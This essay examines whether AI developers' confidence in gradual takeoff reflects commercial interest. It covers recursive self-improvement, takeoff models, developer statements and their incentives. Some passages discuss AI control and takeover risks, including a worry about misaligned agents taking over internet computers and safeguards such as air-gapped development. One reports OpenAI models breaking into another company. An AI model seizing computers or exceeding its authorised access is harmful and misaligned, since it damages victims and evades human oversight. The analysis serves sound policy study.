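# Commercial bias in AI developers' confidence that AI progress will be gradual

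## Gradual takeoff and why developers' forecasts of it matter

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Their leaders have often told the public that AI will improve in steps small enough for people to notice and fix mistakes. This forecast may be right, but it also serves the developers' commercial interests, because investors, customers and legislators who believe it have less reason to ask a company to slow down. Commercial bias is the part of a developer's confidence that comes from those interests.

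### Takeoff and the feedback argument

Researchers use the word "takeoff" for the transition from AI roughly as capable as people to AI far more capable than people. A gradual takeoff is slow enough, and moves in small enough steps, for people to watch it and respond, while a rapid one is largely over before they can. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

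In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring takeoff by the output of the world economy instead. He counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles (and, likewise, over eight years before it doubles over two). At 3 percent growth a year, roughly the recent pace of the world economy, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one requires 100 percent. Christiano's slow takeoff therefore includes a worldwide boom far beyond anything in the economic record, and it counts as slow only because the smaller boom comes first, where people can see it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), gives his reason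 for expecting that order. He expects AI to speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, and then dramatically, and companies to put each version to use before the next arrives.

The two measures can give different results for the same takeoff. If a company internally went from human-level to vastly superhuman AI in a few months, and the rest of the economy then needed years to absorb the result, output might well double over four years before it doubled over one. Christiano's measure would class that takeoff as slow and Bostrom's as moderate. During those few months, almost nobody outside the company would know about it.

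The case for a rapid takeoff starts from feedback. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good, a statistician, called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats his short passage as the basic statement of the argument. This loop, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's article *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and says the company has not reached that point. A partial loop, in which people still choose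 the goals, already produces some feedback.

Good's argument gives a direction and no speed. Nothing in it rules out that the second machine takes a century to design the third. Bostrom tried to supply the speed with a ratio, which *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the relevant chapter of his book, gives as follows:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

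Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve by adding effort. While people do nearly all the work, optimization power grows only as fast as companies can hire and spend. Past a point that Bostrom calls crossover, the system itself does most of the work, so each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next. If effort then rises in proportion to ability, the speed of growth depends on recalcitrance. Ability grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, faster than exponentially if it falls, and linearly if it rises in step with ability. Bostrom expected effort to rise and recalcitrance to hold steady or fall, so he thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

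The speed of takeoff then depends on how near crossover is and how recalcitrance behaves after it. The reading guide finds Bostrom's argument weak on the first point and gives an example. If Google makes search 10 percent faster and its staff spend half a percent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 percent of its work time. Its next improvement then arrives 1.0005 times as fast, which is negligible feedback. Some of Bostrom's sources of sudden gains have also become less plausible. He suggested that a human-level machine might leap ahead by reading the whole internet, but developers now train their models on that text from the start, and Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that models will have used up the good public text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

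On the other side, AI now does far more than half a percent of a developer's own work. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged in May 2026. That share does not show how much research has sped up, because the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall pace (Amdahl's law, in computing). If AI eliminated nine tenths of a project's working time, the project would go at most ten times as fast. Anthropic says it has already met this problem, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

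Computing power is the bottleneck researchers argue about most, and in June 2026 Tom's Hardware described the dispute as unsettled. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, thinks there is a chance that a shortage of computing power would not slow the loop until its late stages. Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, answers that this depends on whether more thinking can substitute for computing power. If research needs both in roughly fixed proportions, a million additional AI researchers will mostly be waiting for chips. Some people go further and expect such constraints to hold back progress however much AI contributes. They think a decade or more might pass between AI that can fully automate research and AI that is superhuman at nearly everything. Sarma and colleagues treat this as a third position, alongside the gradual and rapid views.

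Smooth progress can also be fast. In 2023, Davidson built a mathematical model of takeoff in which AI takes over research tasks bit by bit. Sarma and colleagues report that, under a wide range of assumptions, it may still take only a few years to go from AI that marginally speeds up research to AI that can fully replace human researchers. So a forecast of continuous progress, meaning progress without jumps away from the earlier trend, is not the same as a forecast of gradual takeoff.

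### What the answer changes

The dispute matters because it affects when safety effort is needed. Safety effort means the staff, computing power, testing, delay and outside oversight that a company or government devotes to preventing harm from AI. In a gradual takeoff, much of this effort can wait for evidence. A company releases a model, users and testers find its faults, engineers fix them, and the company applies the lessons to the next model. This works only if faults appear before they can do irreversible harm and the next system is similar enough to the last for the lessons to carry over.

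In a rapid takeoff, the first system whose faults could do irreversible harm may arrive before anyone has understood what went wrong with its predecessor, and it may differ so much from that predecessor that the old fixes no longer work. Developers would then need to have worked out how to control it beforehand, either on weaker systems or in theory. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same point about institutions, arguing that by default there will be no time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error". For instance, agreements to share power after human-level AI arrives are feasible only if people work on them in advance.

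The faster AI progresses, the less a lesson from current systems may be worth by the time it is learned. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and Anthropic puts the more recent doubling time at about four months. Suppose that finding and repairing some class of fault takes a year. At the older rate, the newest systems would by then handle tasks about 3.3 times as long as those on which the fault was first found. At the newer rate, the tasks would be 8 times as long. Task length is only a crude measure of how different or dangerous a system is, but at the newer rate the same year-long repair would come much later in the technology's development.

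Someone who believes takeoff will be gradual has a reason to postpone some of this work, and if that belief is wrong, it will be too late to do it. The forecast is therefore useful to anyone who would rather not pay for the work now.

### The developer as witness

AI developers hold much of the evidence that could settle the question. They use their models before the public does. For example, Anthropic's charts of its own coding output mark a period when only its staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview. Developers also know how much of their research AI now does, where it fails, and what they expect from the next training run. Anthropic points out that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that direct evidence from within the companies is needed. Sarma and colleagues, writing from outside the companies, also judge that the most informative data are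 internal productivity figures, logs of code changes and analyses of the research process, all of which belong to the developers.

What does get out, they add, comes largely from researchers at those companies, who have incentives to emphasise AI's growing part in the work. (The RAND report is itself less detached from the industry than it might seem. Its authors disclose that models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text, with human researchers directing, checking and revising it.)

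An interested party is someone who gains or loses according to what others believe about a question, even if that person is sincere. Frontier developers fit this definition well. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public when it published its June article. The shares were trading by the end of November, and they rose about 8 percent on the morning that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a waiting period before new models may help to build their successors, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) relays in *AI*. One morning's trading cannot show why investors bought, but the share price of a company in this position can move when its leaders talk about the speed of AI.

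Larger sums are also at stake. According to Tom's Hardware, the four largest data centre operators were on course to spend more than $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such spending as independent confirmation of the companies' forecasts, because the firms that invest most are often the ones that make the boldest predictions, and the investments and predictions support each other. Competitive position is at stake too. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier developers wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. An executive who expects a gradual takeoff does not have to choose between falling behind rivals and carrying on regardless, as one who expected a rapid takeoff would.

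The developer has seen more of the evidence than anyone else, but it also profits from being believed. Similarly, a man selling his house knows better than any buyer whether the roof leaks, and a sensible buyer gives his word some weight but does not take it at face value. An epistemic discount is how much less a statement should move a listener because its source has an interest in being believed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener gives gradual takeoff a 50 percent chance, and that an endorsement from a disinterested expert with the same knowledge as the developer would raise that to 80 percent. If the developer's endorsement raises it only to 60 percent, the listener has moved 10 points instead of 30, and has discounted the developer's word by two thirds.

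In this example the listener still ends above 50. Discounting testimony reduces its weight but gives no reason to believe the opposite, and even a complete discount would only return the listener to whatever the rest of the evidence supported. What a developer knows and stands to gain affects how much its word is worth, but not whether takeoff will be gradual. That depends on recalcitrance, computing power and the other matters above, which don't change to suit a company's preferences. People who dislike the companies tend to confuse the two questions and treat the discovery of a motive as a refutation. The discount also doesn't apply to arguments that a listener can check alone. Christiano's argument that weaker versions will come first is no stronger or weaker when a chief executive repeats it, and the listener needs to trust the executive only when he adds that the company's unpublished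 data support it.

Leading developers changed their public position in 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next AI. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that the heads of other large AI companies had joined Amodei's call for a slowdown. A company can benefit from alarm as well as from calm, so anyone judging these forecasts has to look for bias in both directions.

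## Stating exactly what a developer claims

Before discounting a forecast, a listener has to know what the forecast was. "Progress will be gradual" can mean at least four things:

1. Progress has no jumps. Each new system is about as capable as the earlier trend would lead people to expect.
2. Progress is slow in calendar time. Years pass between one level of ability and a much higher one.
3. Progress is visible. People outside the company can see how capable its best systems are while they can still act on the knowledge.
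4. Progress is correctable. The time needed to detect a fault, plus the time needed to repair it, is shorter than the time until the next dangerous step, meaning the next advance after which such a fault could do irreversible harm.

A developer's claim that AI progress will be gradual can mean that capabilities won't jump suddenly, or that people will be able to correct problems as they arise. Developers usually have better evidence for the first claim, but it doesn't imply the second, which is the one someone needs to assess when deciding how much effort to put into safety.

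### Why a smooth curve may not be safe

Even a claim of "no jumps" is incomplete unless the developer says which trend a jump would depart from. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate happen at once, which requires judgment about how to extend the past trend.

Suppose that AI capability, on some agreed measure, first doubles in 7 months, and that each later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before. The second doubling takes 5.6 months and the third about 4.5. The time for ten doublings is

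7 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ÷ (1 − 0.8) ≈ 31 months

If AI capability first doubles in 7 months and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, ten doublings take about 31 months. At a steady pace they would take 70. Capability grows 1,024-fold either way, and neither growth curve has a sudden jump. In the accelerating case, the first five doublings take almost two years, the last five take less than eight months, and the tenth takes about four weeks. (The formula fits infinitely many doublings into 35 months, so something must eventually end the pattern, but not necessarily before the tenth doubling.) A forecaster who had assumed a doubling every 7 months would find AI more than three years ahead of the forecast at month 31, though no single advance caused the gap.

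The shrinking doubling times are not just an arithmetical trick. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, discuss a standard growth model that can produce them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as able as skilled people across most intellectual work.) If AI does all the research, using a fixed stock of chips, the efficiency A of AI software grows as

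dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much additional research effort helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If λ is greater than β, each doubling takes less time than the last. It takes 20 percent less time when λ exceeds β by about 0.32.

Nobody has measured these numbers well. For computer chess, which has the best data, Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83 for λ divided by β, with a standard error of 0.15. The median estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two other fields are above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. At the chess ratio, with β set to 1, each doubling would take about 12 percent longer than the last, and ten doublings from the same 7-month start would take ten and a half years. So the same smooth model allows for either two and a half years or ten. The model also overestimates the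 speed of progress because it leaves out the need for experiments, and underestimates it because it leaves out growth in the number of chips.

Slow progress may still be invisible to the public. A company could spend three years gradually improving a system that only its staff use, then release the result, and the public would see a sudden jump. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not caught, in a model that was then in limited internal use and that outsiders could not examine.

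Progress may be visible without being correctable, because nobody knows how to repair a fault that everyone can see, or because the repair comes too late. Suppose that, in the example above, every doubling is a dangerous step, and that engineers need two months to detect a fault and two more to repair it. They finish in time during each of the first three doublings. The fourth begins after about 17 months, and from then on they finish too late, even though they work as quickly and carefully as before. By the end, three doublings fit into the four months they need to detect and repair a fault.

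### What developers said from 2015 to 2025

Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, set out his early views in two blog posts, *Machine intelligence, part 1* and *Machine intelligence, part 2*, in 2015, before the company existed. He described its strategy in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* in February 2023. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* appeared in March 2025, the Google DeepMind paper in April, and Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* in June. Sorted by the four claims, they look like this:

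| Statement | No jumps | Slow | Visible | Correctable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Machine intelligence*, 2015 | Not claimed | Left open | Not claimed; a task for regulators | Doubted |
| *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, 2023 | Claimed, with little argument | Hoped for, but not in the final stages | An aim of releasing models | Argued for, if takeoff is slow |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Claimed, with little argument | Not claimed | Assumed | Assumed to follow from no jumps |
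| Shah and colleagues, April 2025 | Argued for, relative to inputs | Expressly not claimed | Partly assumed | Argued for, with help from AI |
| Altman, June 2025 | Claimed, with little argument | Not claimed | Assumed | Argued for from history |

In 2015, Altman thought progress might look slow "and then all of a sudden go vertical". He thought it might also be more gradual, but even that scenario was not reassuring, because "we may barely perceive it happening". He wanted governments to make progress visible by having companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do. He also proposed safeguards, such as developing advanced systems only on computers cut off from networks and requiring human intervention at each round of self-improvement. He was not optimistic that these safeguards would work against anything except accidental errors.

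By 2023 Altman was describing the first AGI as a point on a continuum. He still thought takeoff could be slow or fast, and expected even a transition that began slowly to move quickly in its final stages. His call for a gradual transition was mostly a preference, though a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a forecast. He wanted gradual change because it gives the public and its institutions time to understand what is happening and to regulate it. He also wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans for releasing models if the balance between benefits and dangers shifted.

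Two years later OpenAI did make a forecast. It wrote that it "used to view the development of AGI as a discontinuous moment" but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It offered little support for the change beyond observing that models had been growing steadily more useful for years. From this new view it concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI calls this practice of learning from successive releases iterative deployment.

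OpenAI's conclusion depends on faults being correctable, which does not follow from its premise that progress will come without jumps. OpenAI did not compare the time it takes to find and fix a fault with the time it takes to build the next model, as it would have had to do to connect the two. It did warn that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and said it was open to being wrong about how progress would unfold.

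OpenAI also did not claim that progress would be slow. It expected AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. It pointed out that the public had been able to experience each improvement as it came. For riskier future models, however, OpenAI said it might limit access to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed rather than the AI itself. That could well be prudent, but it would leave outsiders knowing the least about the most important systems.

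*The Gentle Singularity* is the most reassuring of these statements, but it forecasts enormous change. Altman imagined AI doing a decade of research in a year, or even a month, and called existing tools "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He thought living through this would probably feel "impressive but manageable", because exponential progress looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back, but is really "one smooth curve".

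That is a fair description of an exponential with a fixed doubling time, which looks the same from every point along it. But Altman also expected the rate of progress to keep accelerating, which would make the curve look different from different points. In the worked example, someone at the start waits seven months for one doubling, while someone almost two years in sees five doublings in the next eight months. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, defines a fast takeoff in its online textbook as growth whose rate itself rises.

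Altman argues from history that mistakes with AI will be correctable. People found new work after the industrial revolution, and he expected society to make plenty of mistakes with AI and "learn and adapt quickly". This is decent evidence that people get used to new technology, but much weaker evidence about a fault that does irreversible harm before anyone can learn from it. His manageable future also depends on a problem nobody had solved, because his own suggested path begins with solving alignment, that is, guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people really want over the long term.

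### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

Of the five, Google DeepMind's paper, by Shah and colleagues, makes the most careful statement. Its "approximate continuity" assumption is that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly with the inputs to AI development, which are computing power, data and research effort. The assumption does not limit how fast capabilities can rise in calendar time. If AI becomes able to do expert-level AI research, Shah and colleagues see a significant chance of a large jump in capabilities relative to calendar time. That would still count as continuous under their definition, because research effort is an input and would have jumped too. They cite Davidson's model, in which the median time from partial to nearly full automation of human cognitive work is three years.

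Part of their evidence comes from other technologies. When thousands of researchers work on one goal, the work divides into many subproblems, and a leap on one usually leaves the others as bottlenecks. Grace and colleagues searched history for exceptions and found several cases in which some measure jumped ahead by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate. They still judged such a leap in AI fairly unlikely.

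Broad tests of AI models mostly support this view. Owen (2024) predicted overall scores on large collections of tasks when training computation grew tenfold, though with errors as large as 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues (2024) were more accurate, predicting the average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point with a twentieth of the computation used for the model itself.

Progress on single tasks is less orderly. Shah and colleagues looked for cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 percent accuracy in a single increase in scale, and found only a few. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, made this jump on a set of arithmetic word problems, and its successor GPT-4 did on a test that researchers chose to trip up language models. Each used roughly ten or more times as much computation as the models before it.

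Some apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a task has 20 steps and a model fails when it gets any of them wrong, raising its reliability on each step from 90 to 99 percent raises its success on the whole task from 12 to 82 percent. A researcher who plots per-step reliability sees a modest improvement, while a customer sees a product that has suddenly started to work. Shah and colleagues concede that the customer's measure is often the one that matters, and that researchers may find the smooth measure only after the jump has surprised them.

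They also considered specific reasons to expect a future jump. The one they took most seriously was that AI might cross a threshold, such as a level of coherent reasoning that unlocks many abilities together. They expect thresholds to have little effect, because other technologies have them too and still seldom jump. A wholly new approach to building AI could break the pattern, and they say they would then have to rethink their strategy. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes such shifts as inherently hard to predict and likely to come when the current approach stops producing progress.

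Overall, the evidence makes a respectable case for "no jumps relative to inputs". Shah and colleagues also explain what would count against it in practice. They can tolerate sudden gains that are rare, affect only narrow abilities, and do not take a model from incapable to reliable in one step. Outsiders can check future models against that standard.

Their case for correctability also assumes that AI will speed up safety research as much as it speeds up capabilities research. Since progress might accelerate, they plan to have AI do more and more of the safety work, so that finding and repairing faults speeds up too. If this works, progress could be both fast and correctable, but benchmark trends cannot show whether it will.

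### The dispute over GPT-2

In 2025, OpenAI illustrated its change of view with its decision to withhold the full version of GPT-2 when it announced the model in February 2019. GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI presented the decision as an example of "outsized caution" relative to a system's apparent power, which made sense only to people who expected AGI to arrive suddenly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a version of the page that has "disproportionate" instead of "outsized".

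The company gave different reasons at the time. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists fake news articles, impersonation, abusive content and spam. OpenAI published a much smaller version of the model and promised to revisit the strategy in six months. In May it released a model with 345 million parameters. This staged release was effectively iterative deployment, and OpenAI explained that it gives people time to assess each model and its effects before the next one comes out. The company's later report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), adds that OpenAI published the two largest versions after finding minimal evidence of misuse and learning from outside partners.

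Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who co-wrote the 2019 announcement, made the same point in public, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. He asked which part of the decision had rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous, and answered, "None of it." He worried more that OpenAI was treating concerns as alarmist by default, so that anyone who wanted to delay a release would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

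The written record supports Brundage's account better than OpenAI's, though he was defending a decision he had helped to make and OpenAI's account has some basis. The 2019 announcement quoted the company's expectation that safety concerns would reduce its publishing in future, and called GPT-2 a possible early case. The caution was therefore partly practice for stronger models. But a company can practice for stronger models without expecting them to arrive in a single leap, and OpenAI didn't mention a leap in 2019.

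The disagreement affects how OpenAI should treat its next model. If OpenAI was cautious in 2019 because of a mistaken theory of takeoff, that reason no longer applies once it gives up the theory. But if it was cautious because it didn't know what people would do with a new kind of system, it has the same reason for caution each time it builds another new kind, even if progress is gradual.

### Other replies to OpenAI

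The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that opposes the race to superhuman AI, published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, whose single author does not speak for the whole organisation. The response criticises OpenAI for promising both a gradual, manageable transition and a radical transformation of the world. The charge of contradiction goes slightly too far, because progress can be both continuous and radical, as the worked example shows, and OpenAI had said when the transformation would start, not how long it would take. The response also argues that being able to predict an upheaval does not by itself make it safer, which is harder to answer.

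The author also offers an explanation in the reply, writing that OpenAI needed to have changed its mind about something because it often makes decisions that would be dangerously misguided by its own earlier standards. As evidence that OpenAI's memory is convenient, the author cites the company's example of a safety method that improves as AI does, in which AI-written critiques help people notice errors. That research dates from June 2022, and a year later OpenAI announced that its existing alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence. OpenAI did omit that announcement, but the omission does not establish why it changed its forecast, since a company may also drop an old view because events have gone against it.

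Mowshowitz doubted that events had shown AI progress to be gradual. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he lists GPT-3, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and other OpenAI releases as plausible jumps. He gives no measure or trend to compare them against, so the list is weak evidence, and the benchmark studies suggest that progress has been gradual.

Mowshowitz's argument about precautions is stronger. He uses "phase change" to mean a point at which existing safety measures stop working or no longer match the threat. Capability can rise smoothly past such a point. If a process needs a person for only one remaining step, a small improvement can mean it no longer needs anyone. A developer who responds only to the harms it can already see will respond too late if capability is growing exponentially. Mowshowitz supported iterative deployment for the models of the time, with proper precautions,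 but only if the developer also uses it to work out when to stop.

Mowshowitz also questioned OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as either a setback or a learning opportunity for safety, depending on one's theory of takeoff. He thought its main effect was to set off a surge of use, interest and spending, and to bring OpenAI capital. If so, a release may help a company find faults sooner but also bring the next dangerous step closer. Both effects bear on how well developers can correct mistakes, but OpenAI counted only the earlier discovery of faults.

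Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes. He was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little. Even if research advances smoothly, successive products can differ a lot if the company releases few of them.

### The case for the gradual view

The gradual view is older than the companies that now benefit from it. In 2008, seven years before OpenAI existed, the economist Robin Hanson argued against very rapid self-improvement in a blog debate, since collected, with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. AI Impacts, which is not an AI developer, found no convincing argument that large discontinuities are more likely in AI than in technologies generally, where they are very rare, though it considered the question open. Christiano is a weaker example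 of an outsider, because he worked at OpenAI when he published his definition of slow takeoff. Commercial interest therefore can't explain where the view came from, though it may help explain why companies took it up.

This outside support from AI Impacts covers only jumps in progress, not correctability. Google DeepMind also drew on AI Impacts' research for its argument about other technologies, so their agreement on that point should not count as two independent findings.

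The best argument for correctability is that theory has poorly predicted which faults matter. After about two years of selling access to its language models, OpenAI reported that actual misuse often differed from what it had feared most. A developer that waited and prepared only for the dangers it imagined would have missed some of the real ones. Shah and colleagues add that a model's users are collectively likely to discover abilities its developer missed. Both points favour a long series of modest releases over a single large one, provided the faults that appear along the way are survivable.

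Altman's 2023 essay goes further and argues that developers should want AGI soon. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was a short wait for AGI followed by a slow takeoff. The reasoning depends on a compute overhang, a stock of chips much larger than current AI systems use. If AGI arrives after the world has built a great many chips, a developer could immediately run a vast number of copies, and takeoff might be very fast. If it arrives while chips are still scarce, takeoff has to wait for factories to make more. An early start may also make it easier for developers to coordinate, perhaps because there are still few of them.

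This trade is good only if time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. That is plausible, because researchers could study systems close to the dangerous ones during takeoff, and governments tend to act on problems they can see. If hurrying removes 12 months of preparation and adds 6 months to the takeoff, the trade is worthwhile if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it.

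The argument's weak point is that developers can choose to build AGI sooner, but the speed of the takeoff that follows depends largely on the technology. If takeoff is fast anyway, they will have given up the 12 months and gained nothing. Hurrying is meant to help coordination, but it can also make it harder, because a successful release attracts money and rivals, as ChatGPT did. Chips may not stay scarce either. In 2025 Altman himself described "a flywheel of compounding infrastructure buildout", in which the money AI makes pays for more data centres. Once AI can do AI research, developers could also move chips from serving customers to that research, which would give them much of the overhang that an early start was supposed to avoid.

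## Finding which way the developer's interests push

In 2023, Altman argued for building AGI soon, which OpenAI was already trying to do. His argument may still be right, but listeners have reason to ask how far OpenAI's interests shaped it. However, a critic can find a motive for almost anything a company says. They can claim that a chief executive who expects gradual progress is trying to reassure regulators, and that one who expects rapid progress is trying to excite investors. Someone who reasons this way will find bias in whichever forecast they already disliked.

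A listener can guard against this by listing the company's interests before judging the forecast. The list starts with the groups whose decisions affect the company. For each group, the listener asks what it is deciding, which belief about AI progress would lead it to decide in the company's favour, and how much the company stands to gain or lose.

### Interests by audience

| Audience and its decision | Company's gain from belief in gradual progress | Company's gain from belief in rapid progress | Company's loss from belief in rapid progress |
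|---|---|---|---|
| Investors: whether to fund it | Steadier returns, with less risk that governments interrupt sales | More money, because the leaders might capture an enormous market | Doubts about a race that costs more than it earns |
| Regulators: whether to restrain it | Less reason for binding rules, or for hurry | Political weight, and perhaps rules that burden rivals | Orders that hold back its own models |
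| Customers: whether to buy | Confidence that someone will fix faults in time | Fear of falling behind competitors who buy | Fear of a product that nobody fully controls |
| Recruits and staff: whether to join or stay | Reassurance that the work is safe to continue | A sense that the work is historic | Resignations, and internal pressure to slow down |
| The public: whether to tolerate it | Fewer demands for a halt | Attention and prestige | Hostility, which reaches legislators |

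The strength of these effects depends on the company and the date. For Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, investors mattered a great deal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A market that size is plausible only if AI takes over a large part of the world's paid work. Smaller companies can also raise money on the prospect of rapid progress. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the technology analyst Michael Spencer as observing that the latest very large early funding rounds went to startups working on recursive self-improvement. Investors may still dislike what a race costs. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on building the most capable models "may not be the best sales pitch".

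Warning about recursive self-improvement can both help and hurt a developer's position with regulators. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to talk to lawmakers about the subject in the months after its June article. A company that explains a frightening technology to a legislature may end up helping to write the law. But the same warnings can lead a government to act against the company. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had to delay its full release. Speaking out can also lose a company goodwill. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Washington had begun to lose patience with AI leaders and to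 see them as a political liability.

A reputation for caution helps with hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down about this, so that those companies will copy the practice. That may well improve the industry, but it also means that public worry about AI helps Anthropic hire people its rivals want.

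The table covers only beliefs about speed, but a statement about speed usually comes with one about danger, which can have the opposite effect on the developer's interests. In late July, days after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into another company, Altman said on a podcast that "We're now, like, in the singularity", meaning that AI had begun to improve itself. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026) reports that he expected this to be "awesome for the world" and called some rival companies' visions "quite terrifying". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that he told reporters on Capitol Hill that same week that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI. The two remarks are compatible and both assume rapid progress, but the podcast's listeners heard mostly about benefits and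 the reporters about restraint. The most profitable belief for a developer to spread is probably that AI is advancing very fast and that the developer has it under control.

### What developers said about speed in 2026

Anthropic published the most evidence. Besides the share of code that Claude writes, its June article reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and expected the fourfold estimate to be somewhat too high.

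The article also described two tests of research ability. In one, a model tries to make a small AI training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The other test used 129 moments when a human researcher had taken a wrong turn. A separate AI judge compared the human's next step with one suggested by a model. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 51 percent of the time, and that from the best model of April 2026 64 percent of the time. On another 127 moments when the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Anthropic concluded that AI development would probably bring compounding gains, with people still setting the direction. It considered full recursive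 self-improvement plausible but not inevitable, and a stall unlikely.

The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* made the most cautious claim. Its signers wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", that the resulting acceleration is hard to predict, and that there is a real risk of capabilities outrunning human understanding and control. They presented no data, so the letter's value as evidence depends on who signed it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a count from the day the letter appeared, with 546 signers at Anthropic (9.8 percent of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3 percent) and 199 at Google (1.9 percent), based on LinkedIn's staff figures. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the letter was not purely a staff initiative.

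Pachocki went further on 6 September in *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay on OpenAI's website. He wrote that he strongly expected AI could keep improving at its recent pace until it reached recursive self-improvement. He also expected the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as those of the previous three. He based this on internal results that he did not describe. A companion post from OpenAI, summarised by Fortune (2026), reported that the number of experiments per researcher in mid-August was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. People still set the research priorities, though, and more than half of the successful tasks that took AI agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

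About a week later, Amodei published his claim that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. He linked to Pachocki's essay and Anthropic's account of recursive self-improvement as support. But Anthropic's account dates from early June, so it cannot document a change that began in the summer, and Pachocki was relying on results that outsiders could not see. Amodei also worried, based on judgment rather than measurement, that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over much of the internet's computers. His November essay repeated that everything was now happening faster, but focused mainly on legislation.

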